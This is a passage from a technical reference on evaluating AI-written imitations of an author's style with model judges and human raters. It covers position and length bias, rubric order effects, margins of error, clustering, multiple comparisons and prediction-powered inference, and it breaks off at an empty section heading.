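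A swap test would miss some of the undecided pairs. If the judge chooses independently each time, it will pick the same text twice by chance on 42% of these pairs. Its position consistency would then be about 65%, even though it has a real preference on only 40% of all pairs.

### Recent measurements

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs on topics from coding to role play. They also repeated each original prompt unchanged and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Among older models, it was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o.

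Small values on this measure can still matter if the judge is inconsistent. The imaginary judge above would give a 12-point advantage to a system whose output always appears second, yet it would score only about 10 in 100 because many of its verdicts would also change on repetition. The 2026 models were more consistent, repeating 91% to 98% of their verdicts on these pairs.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These are much cheaper, but all eight had a position bias, of up to 24 in 100. A verdict's probability indicated how likely it was to change. Across most of the study's bias tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

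In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. The share of wins going to the answer shown first differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again, so repeatable verdicts don't show that a judge ignores position. Among the 16 judges with reversal rates on both benchmarks, swapping the answers reversed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 questions with objectively correct answers.

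Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare summaries of the same news article. The prompt allowed ties and asked for a single letter as the answer. The table covers the pairs on which the verdict changed with the order:

| Judge | Changed verdicts | Chose second text both times | Chose first text both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
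| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |

If this test used 1,000 pairs, as the main experiments did, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 91% of them, nearly always because it chose whichever summary came second. The table in the paper doesn't give the total number of pairs.

In tests by Norman and colleagues, the same model's share of first-position wins was only 4.1 percentage points from 50%. Different prompts may explain part of the contrast. Two summaries of one article are also likely to be more alike than two chatbots' answers to a question, and two imitations written for the same request may be as similar as the summaries.

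The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. With so few questions, some of that could be because the better answer happened to come first more often. Still, a judge's position bias on one task may not carry over to another, so the swap test should use the imitations that the judge will compare.

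### Randomising, swapping and statistical correction

Telling the judge to ignore the order isn't enough. Every prompt in the study by Lukassen and colleagues did so, and the typed decision models were still biased. The main remedies change the procedure instead:

| Remedy | Judgements for 1,000 pairs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1,000 | Verdicts that follow position remain as noise |
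| Both orders, with conflicts counted as ties | 2,000 | Weak preferences disappear when a verdict reverses |
| Statistical correction | 1,000, if both orders occur | The result depends on a model of how the judge behaves |

Randomizing the order of the two texts is enough for comparing two systems' win rates, particularly if each system comes first in exactly half of the pairs. It doesn't make any single judgment reliable, so it won't help an assistant choose between two drafts of one email.

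Swapping the order of two drafts shows which verdicts depend on order, but Awuni and colleagues point out that counting every conflict as a tie discards real preferences. Suppose a judge gives one draft a 35% chance of being closer to the author's style when it comes first and 75% when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, yet the average of 55% slightly favours that draft. A judge that reports probabilities therefore allows a better correction for order than one that reports only a letter. Averaging the two probabilities changed the accuracy of the typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

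When a judge strongly favours one position, few of its verdicts stay the same after the two texts are swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have had at most 92 consistent verdicts or ties in 1,000 pairs of summaries. If new pairs are easy to produce, judging twice as many pairs once each in random order usually gives a more precise win rate than judging each pair in both orders, for the same number of judgements. Judging in both orders is more precise only if more than half of the verdicts conflict.

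Researchers can also swap the order within only some pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests doing this for near-ties, to avoid doubling the cost of the whole test. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers a way to choose which pairs to swap. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which verdicts would reverse, using judges' internal activity during one comparison. For all four judges, the classifiers predicted reversals better than a method that did not use internal activity. This approach requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

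Statistical correction estimates each judge's position bias together with the systems' scores, using the formula given earlier. Cai and colleagues' method requires each judge's comparisons to link all the systems, directly or through other systems. The order must also vary enough to separate the effect of position from that of quality. With two systems, each must sometimes come first. If system B always came second, its wins could reflect either its quality or its position.

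The DIAL study collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges on three benchmarks of chatbot answers. One test used five order-sensitive judges and kept only 5% of the comparisons in the opposite order. A method that ignored order did markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL remained stable. DIAL also remained stable after the addition of eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

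Averaging the two orders can distort the scores when there are many systems. With a bias of 0.85, averaging shrinks a true difference of 1 unit by 15% but a difference of 3 units by 10%, so the results no longer fit one consistent set of scores. This doesn't change which of two systems comes out ahead. DIAL gives each system one score and each judge one position bias, so its correction could be wrong for some imitations if the bias varies with the author or the length of the texts. It also needs some human comparisons to align the judges' preferences with people's.

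Removing position bias may improve agreement with people only slightly. In *LCES* (2025), language models compared pairs of student essays, and a program converted their choices into grades. On one collection of essays, Mistral-7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs when their order was reversed. Correcting for this raised its agreement with human grades, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large errors more, from 0.510 to 0.536. On another collection, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.649 to 0.653.

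### Length

Early model judges tended to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text added nothing. Recent results are more mixed. Lukassen and colleagues padded one answer in each of 500 pairs and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while all five models from 2026 penalised it. The 2026 models changed their verdicts too often when the better answer was padded.

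Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), though they warn that other prompts and tasks might give different results. These values are surprisingly small, because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.02 with this many pairs. A correlation near zero can also hide opposite effects if a judge rewards useful detail and penalises padding.

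Length can be legitimate evidence in judgements of style. The three emails at the start of this reference have 7 to 11 words each, while system A's reply has 9 words and system B's has 34. A statistical adjustment that removed all effects of length would also remove the credit that A's reply should get for matching the emails in length.

Swapping the order of the candidates doesn't correct for length bias. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model of position bias could also handle differences in length, because these differences change sign when the candidates swap places. But a judge that favours long texts will choose the same candidate in both orders, as it would if that candidate were really closer to the author, so the swap can't separate length bias from stylistic similarity.

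A better test starts from the author's usual length. If someone's replies to invitations average 20 words, researchers could take a genuine 20-word reply and prepare two versions, one cut to 15 words and one extended to 25, so that both are equally far from the average. They would keep the wording as typical of the author as possible. If a judge regularly picks the longer version, and careful readers who know the author don't, the judge probably has a length bias.

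Researchers can also require both systems to write to the author's usual length. Judges can then compare how well each system captures the rest of the style, but the test no longer measures which system would have chosen the right length unprompted. Choosing the right length matters for an email assistant, so it makes sense to report results with and without the requirement.

### Order effects in rating scales

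Position effects may occur even when a judge rates one text at a time, because the prompt often includes a *rubric*, a list that describes what each score means, and the scores in that list have an order. *Split and Merge* (2023) treated position effects as a problem only for comparisons.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models as judges of chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. They listed a rubric's five scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that responded only to the text would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gave. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

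Xu and colleagues also found that when one prompt asked for several ratings, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a 5-point scale. They didn't test ratings of stylistic similarity, but a prompt that asks for separate ratings of diction, punctuation and sentence structure could have the same problem.

These shifts can change which text wins. Xu and colleagues compared the usual order of scores with an average over the ten orders, for prompts with four candidate answers or summaries. The two methods picked different top candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection. Ties probably account for part of this. A judge that sees one fixed order gives mostly whole-number scores, and averaging over the ten orders can separate tied candidates.

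Averaging ratings over several orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement achieved with ten, and using five gave 87%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but giving it worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the position effect by about a third.

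### Why ratings crowd together

Model judges often give most texts the same few scores. The tied ratings in the known-authorship test by Cho and colleagues are one example. Suppose a judge gives 60% of imitations a 4, 30% a 5 and 10% a 3. Two imitations chosen at random will tie with probability

0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.46

compared with 0.20 if the judge used all five scores equally often. Nearly half of the possible comparisons would produce no winner.

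A language model judge assigns a probability to each possible score but usually outputs only the most likely one, which can discard useful information. Suppose it gives one imitation a 55% chance of scoring 4, a 40% chance of 5 and a 5% chance of 3, and gives another a 55% chance of 4, a 40% chance of 3 and a 5% chance of 5. Both receive a 4, although their probability-weighted average scores are 4.35 and 3.65.

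Researchers can recover some of this detail by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, or by asking for several ratings with some randomness in the output and averaging them. Xu and colleagues found that the second method raised Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings of stories from 0.22 to 0.31, but the other five judges gained little.

Using a longer rating scale does not reliably reduce position effects. For most of the six judges, these effects were weakest on scales with three or five points and stronger on scales with two or nine. Gemma-3-27B's position effect roughly doubled from the 5-point scale to the 9-point scale.

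### Order and scale effects in human raters

Order can influence people too. *JudgeLM* (2023) cites 1984 and 2006 studies of human decisions, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes position bias as common in people. Neither paper measures this bias in readers who compare imitations of an author, and there seems to be little direct evidence on that.

In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues described earlier, each reader saw the two imitations in random order. If the researchers recorded that order, they could count how often readers chose the first imitation and so test whether position affected their choices. The random order would have kept any preference for one position from favouring the AI or the human writers, but such a preference could still have pulled the win rates towards 50%.

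Showing every reader the same order would create a different problem, because a shared preference for one position would count as agreement. Suppose readers choose the second text 70% of the time without reading either. Two of them will agree on 58% of pairs. If each system comes second in half of the pairs, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.16, which is higher than the 0.10 for general readers on prompted AI in the real experiment. Position bias can also inflate agreement between people and a model judge if both favour the second text. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a new random order for every reader and every pair.

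Human ratings also produce ties. The news summaries in the *BayesJudge* study came with ratings from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as fluency and relevance. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's four ratings of a summary and compared the averages. Experts' averages were equal in 15.9% of comparisons and crowd workers' in 13.9%. A single 5-point rating of style would probably produce more ties than an average of four ratings.

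Zhang and colleagues also controlled for differences in strictness between raters by always comparing two ratings from the same person, since a strict rater marks down both summaries. Researchers who collect pointwise ratings of imitations can do the same by having each reader rate both systems' versions.

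## How to read small score gaps between models

Suppose researchers report that system A's imitations averaged 3.6 out of 5 for stylistic similarity and system B's averaged 3.5. Even if the judge favoured neither system, repeating the test with different prompts and raters would produce a different gap, and B might score higher. A gap is evidence that the systems differ only if it is large compared with how much it varies between such repeats.

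### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Why it changes the gap | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A may be better at apologies and B at invitations | More prompts |
| Target authors | A may capture terse writers better than chatty ones | More authors |
| Raters | People differ in taste and make mistakes | More raters |
| Generations | A system writes a different text each time | More texts per prompt |
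| Judge runs | A model judge may change its verdict on the same pair | Repeated verdicts |

For pointwise ratings, a short formula shows how much prompts and raters contribute. Suppose each system writes one text for each of *n* prompts, and *k* raters score each text. Let *s* be the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the true gap from prompt to prompt, and *r* the standard deviation of one rater's errors. The variance of the average gap is

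s²/n + 2r²/(nk)

The 2 appears because the ratings of both systems' texts contain errors. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in the gap. A 95% margin extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gap.

With s = 0.6, r = 0.9, 100 prompts and three raters per text, the variance is 0.0036 + 0.0054 = 0.0090. The standard error is about 0.095 and the margin about ±0.19. A measured gap of 0.1 is compatible with a true gap from −0.09 to 0.29, so the test doesn't show which system is better.

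Even an unlimited number of raters would remove only the second term, leaving a margin of ±0.12, because the 100 prompts are only a sample of what people might ask for. Spreading the 600 ratings in the test above over 300 prompts, with one rater per text, would reduce the margin to ±0.16. Some texts would still need two or more raters so that the researchers can estimate *r*.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of prompts has to be

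n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s² + 2r²/k) / gap²

Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.1 takes about 700 prompts. With 100 prompts, the chance of detecting it is only 18%, and the measured gap would have to exceed 0.19, nearly twice the true gap, to count as significant.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula of the same form for tests of language models, with repeated answers from each model in place of repeated ratings. In one example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. More answers could not reduce it below 6.6 points. Miller advises against making a model's output less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

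### Errors that more prompts don't reduce

The formula covers only errors that average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the choice of judge, the prompt wording and randomness in the output add errors that don't shrink as researchers test more items. In the paper's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals therefore missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

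The choice of rating scale and judge can greatly affect results. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that changing the rating scale alone could shift measured bias by up to 0.93 points. In classification tasks, switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, although accuracy rarely changed much. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), prompts were the largest source of variation in individual scores for chatbot answers. Averaging over many prompts removed most of that variation from the final benchmark scores, and differences between judges accounted for over 94% of the remaining variation.

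When the same judge scores both systems, much of the error from its being too strict or too generous cancels out. If two papers use different judges or scales, a gap between their scores may not reflect any difference between the systems. Even within a single study, the error doesn't cancel if the judge is generous to only one system. Repeating the test with a reworded prompt and a judge from another model family can reveal this bias, especially if the gap changes direction.

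### How judge errors shrink a gap

A model judge's random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, as human raters' mistakes do. Suppose A's text really is closer to the author's style in a share *w* of pairs, and the judge is right with probability *q* whichever text should win. A then wins the pairs it deserves when the judge is right, and the pairs that B deserves when the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = qw + (1 − q)(1 − w)

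GPT-4.1 was right on about 68% of the pairs of AI drafts in the test by Jangra and colleagues. With that accuracy, a true win rate of 60% appears as

0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.536

or 53.6%. The judge preserves only 2q − 1, or 36%, of the distance from 50%. A smaller distance takes many more pairs to detect. The table gives the approximate number of independent pairs needed for 80% power:

| True win rate | Perfect judge | Judge right 90% of the time | Judge right 68% of the time |
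|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 310 | 1,500 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,700 | 38,000 |

Researchers who know *q* can invert the formula to estimate the true win rate:

w = [observed − (1 − q)] / (2q − 1)

This turns 53.6% back into 60%, but it also multiplies the margin of error by 1 / 0.36. With 1,000 pairs, the margin grows from ±3.1 points for the observed win rate to ±8.6 for the corrected one. The value of *q* is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's accuracy ran from about 64% to 71%. That range alone would move the corrected win rate between 58% and 63%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this kind of correction produced intervals too wide to be useful.

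Symmetric errors can shrink a gap but can't create one on average. Uneven errors can. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a more general formula for judges that mark answers right or wrong, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that it also applies to win rates. If the judge is right with probability *a* when A's text is closer and *b* when B's is closer, then

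observed win rate of A = aw + (1 − b)(1 − w)

Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but the judge is right on 75% of the pairs that A should win and only 61% of those that B should win. A's observed win rate is then 57% (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.39). The judge's average accuracy is 68%, so a researcher who assumed symmetric errors would adjust A's win rate from 57% to 69%, even though the systems are tied. Errors like these could arise if the judge favors its own outputs or longer texts.

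In a real example from Fiedler, Mistral Large judged maths answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the judge's raw verdicts put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead. On biology questions, the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models' biology scores could therefore produce a confident result that puts the wrong model ahead. Judging style is a different task, but a judge could also be less accurate on one system's imitations than on another's.

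An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for a judge's systematic errors. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the uncorrected 95% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate never contained the true value when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

### Testing two methods on the same texts

Jangra and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored higher than BLEU on AI drafts, 67.8% to 63.1%, but the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Neither were its leads over two similar measures of shared wording. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally accurate, and researchers usually call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

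Because both methods judged the same 636 pairs, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair that both methods got right or both got wrong. The remaining pairs show which method is better. If GPT-4.1 alone is right on *b* pairs and BLEU alone on *c*, the gap in standard errors is approximately

(b − c) / √(b + c)

A lead of 4.7 points on 636 pairs means that one method got about 30 more pairs right than the other. If 140 pairs were right only for the leading method (b) and 110 only for the other (c), the gap would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. If those counts were 65 and 35, the gap would be 3.0 standard errors, which is clear evidence. The same lead is therefore stronger evidence when the two methods make different mistakes less often.

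The separate intervals for GPT-4.1 and BLEU are compatible with anything from no lead for GPT-4.1 to a lead of about 10 points, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. But it gives little reason to pay for GPT-4.1 on accuracy alone in this setting.

Pairing also works for ratings. Some prompts are hard for every system, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each prompt removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can let researchers detect differences several times smaller, particularly when they average out the randomness in the models' own answers.

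In the test by Cho and colleagues, people scored 85.4% and GPT-4o scored 89.5%, a gap of only about one standard error. The human score has a standard error of 3.5 points if the 100 judgements were independent. GPT-4o's is 2.3 points, so the standard error of the 4.1-point gap is about 4.2. Testing people and GPT-4o on the same 100 pairs would have measured the gap more precisely.

### When 400 comparisons are fewer than they seem

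Margins of error are also too narrow when researchers treat related judgements as independent. Miller calculated standard errors for one reading test in which many questions shared a passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, because a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several of its questions. Imitations of one author form a *cluster* in the same way as questions about one passage.

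A common approximation is to multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of judgements per cluster and ρ is the correlation between judgements in the same cluster. With 40 judgements on each of ten authors and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 4.9 times as large, so the 400 judgements are about as informative as 82 independent ones.

The main experiment by Cho and colleagues has this structure. They compared GPT-4o using their technique, TICL, with DITTO, an earlier method that fine-tunes a small model on an author's writing. On student texts, they report a win rate of 53% with a standard error of 1.24 points. Even 400 independent comparisons would have a standard error of

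√(0.53 × 0.47 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 points, twice the reported figure. And these comparisons weren't independent. The researchers had three writing tasks for each of ten authors and five texts per task from each method. They drew 40 of the 75 possible pairings for each author, so the 400 comparisons reused texts from only 30 tasks.

The reported standard errors appear to use the wrong divisor. Elsewhere in the results, they match the standard deviation of the ten authors' win rates divided by the square root of 200, but a claim about similar authors requires dividing by the square root of ten. With that divisor, the listed win rates give a standard error of about 4.4 points. The margin is about ±10 points, because estimating the spread from only ten authors requires a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96.

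The listed win rates also average 59.5%, not 53%. With a margin of ±10 points, both figures are consistent with an even contest. Similarly, the 54.5% win rate of Claude's imitations over the students' own texts doesn't match the per-author figures behind it, which average 60% with a margin of about ±16 points. That result is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude's imitations usually beat the real texts.

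TICL's advantage over simply putting samples in the prompt is better supported. The table shows how often GPT-4o's imitations of each student beat the student's own text:

| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in the prompt (%) | 20 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 65 | 21 |
| TICL (%) | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 35 | 65 | 31 |
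| Difference (points) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

If the two rows are treated as unrelated, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 7.8 points. Taking the difference for each student first reduces the standard error to 3.3 points, which gives an interval of roughly 2 to 18 points. Pairing removes much of the variation because some students were easy for both methods, such as student 10, and others were hard for both, such as student 8. TICL did at least as well as the other method for all ten students, though student 7 accounts for more than a third of the total improvement.

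Scores from the same rater also form a cluster. In the rating example with a margin of ±0.19, suppose the same three people score everything and each consistently prefers one system's style. If those preferences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, they add 0.04 / 3 to the variance, and the margin grows to ±0.29. Adding raters would reduce this extra variance, but adding prompts wouldn't.

Repeating a study with the same raters has the same limitation. Jangra and colleagues had their three raters repeat the task a month later. Agreement was again highest on content (0.736), followed by style (0.615) and copy-editing (0.385). The order was stable for these three people, but it might differ for another three.

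### Many comparisons at once

A researcher who runs ten independent tests on equal systems has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by requiring each p-value to be below 0.05 / 10. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps researchers call significant, which suits a broad search for promising systems.

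Jangra and colleagues used Holm's method, so the p-value of 0.18 is already corrected for multiple comparisons. GPT-4.1 clearly beat ten of the 13 other measures. If the correction covered only those 13 comparisons, it multiplied the p-values for the remaining three by at most three, and the smallest was about 0.06 before correction. Even without the correction, then, the results would not have shown a convincing lead over any of those three.

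A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every comparison. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across all pairs of models, not just those a user might report. Trying several versions of a prompt and reporting only the best causes the same problem. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, with independent errors and a standard error of 2.5 points each. The highest score will exceed that version's true win rate by 3.8 points on average. Retesting that version on new prompts removes this bias.

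### When raters disagree but the average is clear

A study of student writing shows that raters can disagree about individual pairs and still give a fairly clear overall result. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, which rewrites students' forum posts to make their authors harder to identify while keeping much of the style. For each of 180 posts, raters saw the original and two rewrites, one by SEAMS and one by another method. They chose the rewrite that sounded more like the original writer, or called the two equally similar. The 24 raters were college or graduate students, and each post received three to five ratings.

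| SEAMS compared with | Win rate | Win rate without posts containing placeholder text |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting from a summary and a template | 71.3% ± 6.2 | 65.7% ± 8.2 |
| Rewriting from a summary of similar students' style | 66.5% ± 6.6 | 61.7% ± 7.6 |
| DP-Prompt, a paraphrasing method | 67.1% ± 5.7 | 67.7% ± 5.6 |

SEAMS won every comparison, including those without placeholders such as "[Your Name]" that could have revealed which text came from the other method. But agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.103, about as low as the kappa of general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

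These results are compatible because chance-corrected agreement measures whether raters agree about *which* pairs are exceptions, while the win rate measures which system they prefer overall. If raters each chose SEAMS at random 70% of the time on every pair, they would agree only as often as chance predicts, so kappa would be 0. But 240 such ratings would still put the win rate at 70%, with a margin of about ±6 points. Low kappa even helps in one respect, because four nearly independent ratings of a pair give more information about the overall preference than four ratings that always match.

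Li and colleagues emphasise a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.303. They argue that alpha understates agreement when raters prefer one system at a similar rate on nearly every pair. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and in the imaginary example it would be about 0.28 even though the raters ignore the differences between pairs. A value near 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that raters can tell which rewrites succeeded. The low agreement would matter much more to someone choosing between two rewrites of one post than to someone choosing a rewriting method.

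Raters agreed more when the two rewrites were further apart in style, as measured by an embedding. The correlation was weak (0.17), and Li and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, but the result fits the idea that stylistically close pairs are harder to judge. Researchers comparing two versions of a good system should expect mostly close pairs, and therefore lower agreement than in a test against a much weaker system.

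Li and colleagues calculated the margins by repeatedly resampling posts, which doesn't account for having only 24 raters. If raters' personal preferences for SEAMS had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a margin of ±6.2 would grow to about ±7.4. All three overall win rates would still be above 50%, but the differences between them, at most 4.8 points, are too small to show which rival method was best.

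Letting raters call a tie also made the verdicts more informative. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish a real preference from hidden ties. For example, a system wins 60% of forced choices if it is noticeably closer on 60% of pairs and its rival is noticeably closer on the other 40%. It also wins 60% if it is noticeably closer on 20% of pairs and raters split evenly on the remaining 80% because they see no difference. In the second case, most users wouldn't notice which system they had.

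### A procedure for reading a reported gap

1. **Count the independent units.** Look for the number of prompts, target authors, raters and texts per prompt. If 1,000 comparisons cover eight authors, the result may depend mostly on those eight.
2. **Calculate a rough standard error.** For a win rate near 50%, it is about 50 / √n percentage points, where *n* is the number of comparisons, or 2.5 points for 400. A much smaller published figure needs an explanation, and clusters usually make the true figure larger.
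3. **Look for paired differences.** When both systems answered the same prompts, use the margin of the difference. Two overlapping intervals don't prove that the systems are equal, because pairing may reveal a consistent gap.
4. **Check the judge's accuracy on similar texts.** If the judge is right 68% of the time, a 4-point lead over 50% could stand for a true lead of about 11. It could also come from uneven errors, so look for results from another judge or separate accuracy figures for each system's texts.
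5. **Count the comparisons.** Include the prompts, models and settings that the researchers tried before choosing the ones they report. Give more weight to a result that they repeated on new prompts.
6. **Compare the whole interval with a difference that would matter.** Suppose that a gap under 0.1 on a 5-point scale makes no practical difference. An interval from −0.05 to 0.05 supports treating the systems as equivalent, while one from −0.09 to 0.29 leaves the question open. An interval from 0.02 to 0.06 shows a real gap that is too small to matter.

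## Correcting model judges with a small set of human ratings

Researchers can estimate a model judge's systematic errors by having people rate a small sample of the texts it scores, and then correct for those errors. Having the judge score more texts doesn't reduce them. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts this approach, which accepts that the judge is biased, with the usual strategy of trying to build a better judge.

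### Prediction-powered inference

The main method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a correction to the judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average on texts that only the judge scored + average of (human score − judge score) on texts that both scored

Suppose a system writes 2,200 imitations, and researchers pick 200 of them at random for people to rate from 1 to 5. A model judge scores all 2,200. Its scores average 3.9 on the 2,000 texts that people didn't rate. On the other 200, the human ratings average 3.4 and the judge's scores average 3.8, so the judge's scores are 0.4 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 3.9 + (3.4 − 3.8) = 3.5.

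Rearranging the sum as 3.4 + (3.9 − 3.8) shows the judge's contribution more clearly. The estimate starts from the human average, and the judge's scores only indicate that the 200 texts were slightly worse than the rest. If the judge gave every text an extra point, the corrected estimate would be the same.

How much the judge helps depends on how closely its scores follow people's from text to text. If *h* and *j* are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and *r* is their correlation, then

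standard error = √[j²/2000 + (h² + j² − 2rhj)/200]

With h = 1.0 and j = 0.8, the standard error is 0.066 at a correlation of 0.52, barely below the 0.071 from the 200 human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.85, the standard error falls to 0.041. Below a correlation of 0.44, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human average because the judge's ratings add more noise than they remove.

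A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by multiplying the judge's adjustment (3.9 − 3.8 in the example) by a weight, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers estimate the weight from the data, and it approaches 0 when the judge's scores are unrelated to people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human ratings that would be equally precise without a judge:

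effective number = n / [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

Here *n* is the number of texts that people rated and *N* is the total. The table applies both methods to the example:

| Correlation | Standard error, PPI | Standard error, PPI++ | Effective number of human ratings, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.068 | 218 |
| 0.52 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 265 |
| 0.85 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 583 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's ratings and the human ratings (a correlation of about 0.63). Below a squared correlation of 0.2, researchers may as well use the human ratings alone. Even at 0.4, with 30 human ratings and 300 texts, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 more human ratings.

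### What a judge adds when the task is style

Published correlations between model and human ratings of style vary widely. InstructGPT's ratings of sentiment changes had a correlation of 0.574 with human ratings, which would make 200 human ratings as informative as about 285. GPT-4's correlations on similar tasks, 0.74 to 0.92, would help much more, but they don't apply to imitations of an author.

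The PPI formula depends on the correlation between scores for individual texts, so a correlation between average scores can't be used in it. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.858 between a model judge and human raters on style, but computes it from average scores for five models and four target styles. The correlation for individual texts could be far lower.

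Disagreement among raters limits the gain further. Under the simple assumptions used for the agreement ceiling, the squared correlation between a perfect judge and a single rater equals the raters' kappa. For prompted AI imitations, kappa was 0.58 among experts and 0.10 among general readers. A perfect judge would therefore make 200 expert verdicts as informative as about 420, and 200 general readers' verdicts as informative as 220.

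Real judges add less. GPT-4.1 was right on 68% of pairs when judging AI drafts, and a judge with that accuracy would make the 200 expert verdicts as informative as about 215. Newer models are probably more accurate, but Arawjo advises against this kind of mixed design when human raters can't reach substantial agreement.

There may also be a limit that better statistics can't overcome. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. With such a judge, the 200 human ratings could be worth at most 400, so the 583 in the table would be out of reach.

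### Choosing texts for people to rate

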